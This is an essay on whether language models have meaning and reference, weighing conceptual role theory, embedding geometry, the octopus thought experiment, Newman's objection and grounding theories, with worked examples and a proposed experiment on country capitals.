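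1. The meaning of a concept consists largely in its relations to other concepts.
2. The internal states of language models reproduce many of these relations.
3. Language models therefore have a good part of the meaning.

Philosophers call the first premise conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill support it with cases where reference does not determine meaning. "The king of San Francisco" refers to nobody, but people can still reason that he would live in a grand part of town. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both names without knowing this. A list of examples also doesn't fix what *postage stamp* means, because a stamp could be made of clear glass, or be a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Stamps share a role, which is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When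 credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. On this view, meaning comes in degrees. *Water* meant something before anybody knew its chemical formula, and learning the formula made its role richer.

For the second premise, they cite word analogies, directions that order things from small to big or from safe to dangerous, and a 2017 method that translates between languages by aligning their word vectors without a dictionary. Anders Søgaard, who has defended a similar view, adds evidence from image models. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2023 study in which Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A linear map could match vectors from one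 kind of model to vectors from the other with good precision, and the match was better for larger models.

But the relations in the two premises are not quite the same. The role of *stamp* consists of facts such as that a stamp goes on a letter and not the reverse. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't record which goes on which. Sentence encoders often place a statement closer to its denial than to its paraphrase, although a statement and its denial have opposite consequences. Similarities are therefore only a small part of a conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill use a broader idea of conceptual role that includes how internal states affect one another, and they also point to models' success at answering questions and continuing stories. Those abilities support the second premise much better than distances between embeddings do.

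### Colour words

Colour is a good test case because psychologists have measured which colours look alike, while a model trained only on text has no visual input. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA prompts containing colour terms, then compared the resulting vectors with a standard three-dimensional coordinate system in which distance approximates how different two colours look. Terms for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the match as modest but statistically significant. Karkada and colleagues mention later findings that language models arrange hues in a wheel, and call this "a form of perceptual grounding".

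A colour wheel in the embeddings does not by itself show which word names which colour. Suppose the vectors for *red*, *yellow*, *green*, *cyan*, *blue* and *magenta* form a regular hexagon in that order, and the colours themselves do too. Of the 720 ways to pair the six words with the six colours, twelve preserve every distance, because one can turn the hexagon to six positions and also flip it over. One of the twelve pairs *red* with yellow, *yellow* with green, and so on round the wheel. The colour paired with *yellow* still lies between those paired with *red* and *green*, so nothing in the hexagon shows that the pairing is wrong.

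A little outside information removes the ambiguity. Identifying red leaves two of the twelve pairings, the right one and its mirror image, and then identifying yellow leaves only the right one. Patel and Pavlick tried something like this with GPT-3. They showed it a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and asked for the codes of other names. GPT-3 did well, which Piantadosi and Hill take as a sign that such models already have the right relations and need only a few fixed points.

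GPT-3 may have read many of the answers, though, because web pages list the codes for hundreds of colour names. The results of Patel and Pavlick's spatial test are harder to explain this way. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one character marking a position, and used examples to teach the model a few direction words. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could then apply related direction words that were not in the examples, even when the whole grid was rotated.

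Neither test shows the model an actual colour or place, because RGB codes are also text. The relations that models learn are also incomplete. In the odd-one-out experiments, for example, the text-trained model lacked colour dimensions. The case for meaning is therefore weaker for *red* than for *stamp*. Piantadosi and Hill accept that perception is part of the role of some concepts, and colour concepts are the most obvious candidates.

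### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) hold that a system trained on form alone, meaning the words without whatever they are about, cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one speaker. Its answers may seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut together with the signal for *coconut*, so it couldn't pick one out if asked.

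Bender and Koller make two claims with the thought experiment. The first is about inference: they predict that the octopus would fail at questions about unfamiliar situations, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, which is evidence against the prediction. The second claim is about reference. Good answers can't refute it, because Bender and Koller can accept every answer and still deny that the octopus's signals are about coconuts.

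Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without argument, that reference is the key to meaning. In their view, the octopus lacks one part of the role of *coconut*, what a coconut looks like, but has other parts. It is like people who don't know the formula H₂O, and so couldn't identify water by its chemical composition, but still know a lot about water.

Another reply is that reference matters, but each speaker doesn't need contact with the thing referred to. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy, or about the mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that language models may inherit reference from the same community. One can object that a person who borrows the name *Peano* intends to use it as others do, and already has many words that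 she didn't borrow. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that an output needs the right intentions behind it to have meaning, that models cannot plausibly have them, and that neither deference to a community nor conceptual roles can take their place. This argument is about the meaning of the sentences a model produces, so the vectors inside the model could still represent something, as a fuel gauge represents the fuel level without intending anything.

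Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to the octopus thought experiment with one of their own. In it, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model is trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would link *coconut* to the look and weight of coconuts far more richly than any text model, but it would still only predict records of other people's experience, without ever touching a coconut. Anyone who denies reference to the octopus because it merely predicts signals should therefore deny it to this model as well. Granting reference only to the model requires explaining which difference matters, because having more kinds of signal does not by itself connect any of them to the world.

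### One structure, many domains

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that applies to any attempt to derive reference from structure. Bertrand Russell had suggested that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. Newman replied that knowledge of pure structure is hardly knowledge at all, because almost any collection of things can be described as having any given structure.

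If we label six identical pencils with different colour words, and call two pencils "close" when the vectors for their labels are close, the pencils have exactly the structure of the colour vectors. Any other six objects would do equally well. So if any relation may count, saying that the vectors share a structure with the colours means only that there are enough colours to pair each vector with a different one. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman, among others, for the conclusion that a structural match is not enough for reference.

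One answer is to count only relations that hold independently of the language model. This excludes the closeness of the pencils, which was read off the vectors, but includes the similarity people see between red and orange. The match between text models and image models also qualifies, because neither was built from the other, but only to the extent that the linear map between them works for items that weren't used to fit it.

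An irregular structure can also be matched to objects in fewer ways than a regular one. Three words can be paired with three objects in six ways. If the distances among the words are the same as those among the objects, all six pairings preserve the distances when they are all equal, but only one does when they are 2, 3 and 4. Translation without a dictionary is possible because the vocabulary of a real language is highly irregular.

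Relations with a direction further limit what a structure can fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that structure alone may be enough for logical words such as *and*. Suppose a network has two states, x and y, and an operation that combines them as follows.

| First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | x |
| x | y | y |
| y | x | y |
| y | y | y |

An operation might return x when both inputs are x, and y otherwise. It is *and* if x is "true" and y is "false", but *or* if x is "false" and y is "true", so a table of its inputs and outputs can't determine which one the network computes. The network's inferences can, because P follows from "P and Q" but not from "P or Q". If the network also infers the parts from the combined statement, the operation behaves as *and*, which a table of cosines could never show.

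Even a natural and irregular structure can leave open what a set of vectors is about. Twelve evenly spaced hues have the same structure as the twelve months, so the circle alone doesn't determine whether the vectors are about colours or time. The obvious reason to say they are about months is that they came from texts in which people wrote about months, which is a fact about their history and not their geometry.

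### Similar positions and the same concept

A related dispute concerns when two systems have the same concept. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a brain's space of neural activity, so two people share a concept if the corresponding positions in their brains are similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that positions can be compared only if the two spaces have the same axes. Saying that an axis in each brain stands for brightness already assumes that the two axes have the same content, and the theory was supposed to explain sameness of content.

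Language models raise the same problem. The 700th entry of a vector in Llama doesn't correspond to the 700th entry of a vector in GPT-2, and the two models' vectors have different lengths.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 with a measure that correlates the distances between items in one network with the distances between the same items in the other, so it never compares axes. The example below places three colours in two invented networks, one with two neurons and one with three.

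| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (5, 5, 5) |
| orange | (1, 0) | (5, 5, 7) |
| blue | (1, 3) | (5, 11, 7) |
| Distance from red to orange | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from orange to blue | 3 | 6 |
| Distance from red to blue | 3.16 | 6.32 |

The neurons in the two networks do not correspond by position in the list, but the distances in the second network are exactly twice those in the first, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours and found that the distances agreed well across networks even when the networks received their inputs in different codes. Churchland drew on this work in his reply to Fodor and Lepore.

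The measure solves the problem of comparing axes, but it doesn't determine what either network's vectors are about. A network for hues and a network for months could get a perfect score when compared. The measure can also be too strict. Rescaling can change a model's distances without changing any of its predictions, so two networks that compute the same function can get a low score.

Fodor and Lepore could also point out that a correlation of 0.9 shows only that two concepts are similar, not that they are identical. This matters for any theory that defines meaning by relations, including the distributional approach. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, describe the standard worry that if a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, any change in the system could change every meaning. A person who learned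 one new fact about dogs would no longer mean quite the same by *cat*, but distances make the change measurable. Adding a few articles to the training text should move most words very little, so one could say that *cat* still means nearly what it did. Having nearly the same meaning is enough for translation, where no two languages match exactly, but not for a theory on which two people can disagree only if they share exactly the same concept.

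### What connects a vector to a thing

People use the word "grounding" for several different links. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which the table applies to a representation of *dog*.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as *pet* and *furry* |
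| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a database |

Embedding geometry is relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because the other four kinds tie representations to other representations, which must still be connected to the world. Adding images to a model's training therefore doesn't automatically ground it. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that reference is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

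Their own solution has two conditions, taken from mainstream theories of how brain states represent. A state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and selection or learning must have kept the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes misrepresentation possible. Smoke can't misrepresent because it doesn't have the function of indicating fire. Some neurons in the visual cortex do have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured animals whose neurons detected them, so such a neuron misrepresents when it fires without an edge present.

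Language models can meet the condition on information indirectly. People write about a world that they perceive and act in, so their texts carry information about it, and models pick up some of that information. Most people are connected to enriched uranium only in this indirect way, but their thoughts are still about uranium. In a blog post on the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on people's reports makes it substantially different from the biological case.

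The condition on selection is harder to meet, because next-token training rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers, usually partly on truthfulness, and the model learns to give answers that rank highly. Internal states that help the model give true answers then persist because of the information they carry about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may learn to track the board position, because the position determines which moves are legal.

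But the people who rank answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a false belief, training favours states that fit it, so one could say that the function of these states is to track human opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can often be wrong, just as an animal's alarm can represent danger even if harmless shadows often set it off. This explains how a state about the world could be inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the state is about the world rather than the raters. But the same doubt applies to a pupil who learns everything from one teacher, and few would say that the pupil's beliefs are only about the teacher.

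Readers of the blog post raised a different objection. One commenter wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Another, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune for success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both comparisons, since they claim only that the states have content. But if a controller's states can refer to a boiler's temperature, understanding in any fuller sense requires much more than reference.

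### A test that separates world from text

According to Williams, a structural match contributes to reference only if the system exploits it. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and its success at its task must depend on how well that structure matches the thing represented. Place cells in a rat's brain illustrate both conditions. Each is active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of navigation, the rat uses the links between these cells to find a short route, and the route is good because the links match the layout of the surroundings.

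The first part resembles the test of use. Williams's example is the vector that models add to get from a country to its capital. When Merullo and colleagues added the vector taken from *Poland* and *Warsaw* to a state that would otherwise have produced *Somalia*, the model tended towards *Mogadishu*. However, the addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

The second part is more difficult because anything learned from text matches both the world and the way people write about it. Vectors for colour words that correspond to colours also correspond to how people use those words, and the model may depend only on the usage. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people write. According to Williams, the model's training determines which of these is its task. Next-token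 prediction gives it the task of predicting text, and training on human rankings can give it the task of being right.

Testing which match a model exploits requires cases where the facts about the world differ from the patterns in text. Williams suggests pairs such as Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos, where a country's name probably occurs more often with its largest city than with its capital. Researchers could adjust the vectors in one layer to fit the real capitals better and, in a separate run, to fit the co-occurrence statistics better. The adjustment that improves the model more would show which structure it relies on. Improvement means more accurate probabilities for real text if the model was trained only on prediction, and more true answers if it was trained on rankings.

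A 2023 study by Chen, Gan and colleagues provides a partial test. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then pushed the internal vectors for cities towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away clearly harmed the models' ability to name a city's country, while pushing them closer improved it only slightly. Williams cautions that the models had been trained only to predict text but were scored on geographical truth, and that the researchers didn't test any rival structure, such as one based on which place names occur together. Todd and colleagues also intervened on geometry, by training towards ideal circles, but this couldn't separate the two hypotheses either, because the months have the same order in the calendar as in text.

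The experiment is feasible with open models, and it would make part of a philosophical dispute testable. Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 for this general approach of studying whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. However, someone who thinks that reference requires intentions will not accept even a clear result from an experiment on capitals as evidence of reference.

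### The argument from simple origins

Sceptics sometimes argue that a model can't understand anything if its word vectors come from factorising a table of co-occurrence counts, because the table contains no meanings. The argument usually depends on the word "only", as in "it only factorises co-occurrences".

As stated, the premise is false for a transformer, because no table of word pairs contains the vectors the model computes for new contexts.

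The inference would be doubtful even if the premise were true. A simple procedure applied to simple data can recover something not explicit in the data. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out gravity from measurements of the moon's position, which don't include the forces that determine that position. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a whole system from a record of a single quantity.

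A weight bouncing on a spring is a simple example. Its state at any moment consists of a position and a velocity, and as these change, the state goes round a closed loop. Suppose we record only the position, x(t) = cos t. If we plot each reading against the one a quarter of a cycle earlier, the points are

(cos t, cos(t − π/2)) = (cos t, sin t),

which form a circle. Velocity here is −sin t, so the second coordinate is the velocity with its sign reversed. The list contains no velocities, but the pattern of positions over time does determine them.

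Piantadosi and Hill view text in the same way, as a thin projection of how people use concepts in thought. The analogy shows only that such a reconstruction is possible, because the mathematical results apply to systems that meet specific conditions, and nobody has shown that a community of writers meets them. But the analogy does establish that one can't tell by looking at the data what a learner could extract from them.

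The training objective does not show what the trained system does. By intervening on Llama, researchers discovered that it adds months on circles suited to decimal numbers, which no one would have expected from a description of next-token prediction. Piantadosi and Hill argue more generally that if meaning depends on how internal states relate to each other, then determining whether a model has it requires examining those states, not just the architecture, training data or objective.

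This goes too far about reference, though, for anyone who accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. On their theory, a state's content depends partly on its history, so facts about training are directly relevant. Word2vec does badly by this standard, because its vectors persisted in training for predicting which words occur together, and training never corrected them for being wrong about the world. The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger against reference in word2vec than against inference in a transformer. The simplicity of the training procedure does not count against word2vec, since natural selection is also simple to describe.

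### What a simple origin does take away

The mathematics does damage a different argument, the one that goes from impressive geometry to something deeper than word statistics. How much a finding supports a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(finding if true) / P(finding if false).

A circle of months in a language model is weak evidence that the model represents the calendar in some way that goes beyond co-occurrence, because word2vec, which learns nothing except co-occurrence, also puts the months in a circle. Suppose we think the hypothesis is as likely as not, and expect a circle with probability 0.99 if it is true. Before anyone had explained the circle, we might have given it a probability of only 0.1 if the hypothesis is false, so finding one would have raised our confidence from 50 to 91 percent. Given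 the word2vec result, that 0.1 should be much higher, say 0.95, and finding a circle raises our confidence only to 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but any realistic choice has the same effect.

The same applies to the taxonomy trees that Nava and Wyart derived from word statistics, and probably to the colour wheel. Karkada and colleagues call the wheel a form of perceptual grounding, but they also assume that low-order word statistics produce it. If that assumption is right, the wheel shows that people's colour vision has left traces in their writing that a model can learn. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, this would be relational grounding with an indirect source in perception.

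This objection doesn't apply to findings that word2vec can't reproduce. A table of fixed vectors can't move *May* into the circle of months when a sentence uses it as a month, or turn the sum for a month question into the answer to an arithmetic problem. If such results are unlikely without computation beyond word pairs, they make it considerably more likely that the model performs such computation. They are evidence about inference, but they do little to settle the question of reference.

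Someone who accepts conceptual role theory might instead welcome the comparison and say that word2vec has a little meaning too. Piantadosi and Hill's view of meaning as a matter of degree allows this. But word2vec's vectors play no role in inference until a person computes a cosine and draws a conclusion from it. In a transformer, later layers use the vectors to compute the output, so the system itself can draw the conclusion. Two models could therefore have the same circle of months, but only the one that computes with it would be a candidate for understanding in the inferential sense.
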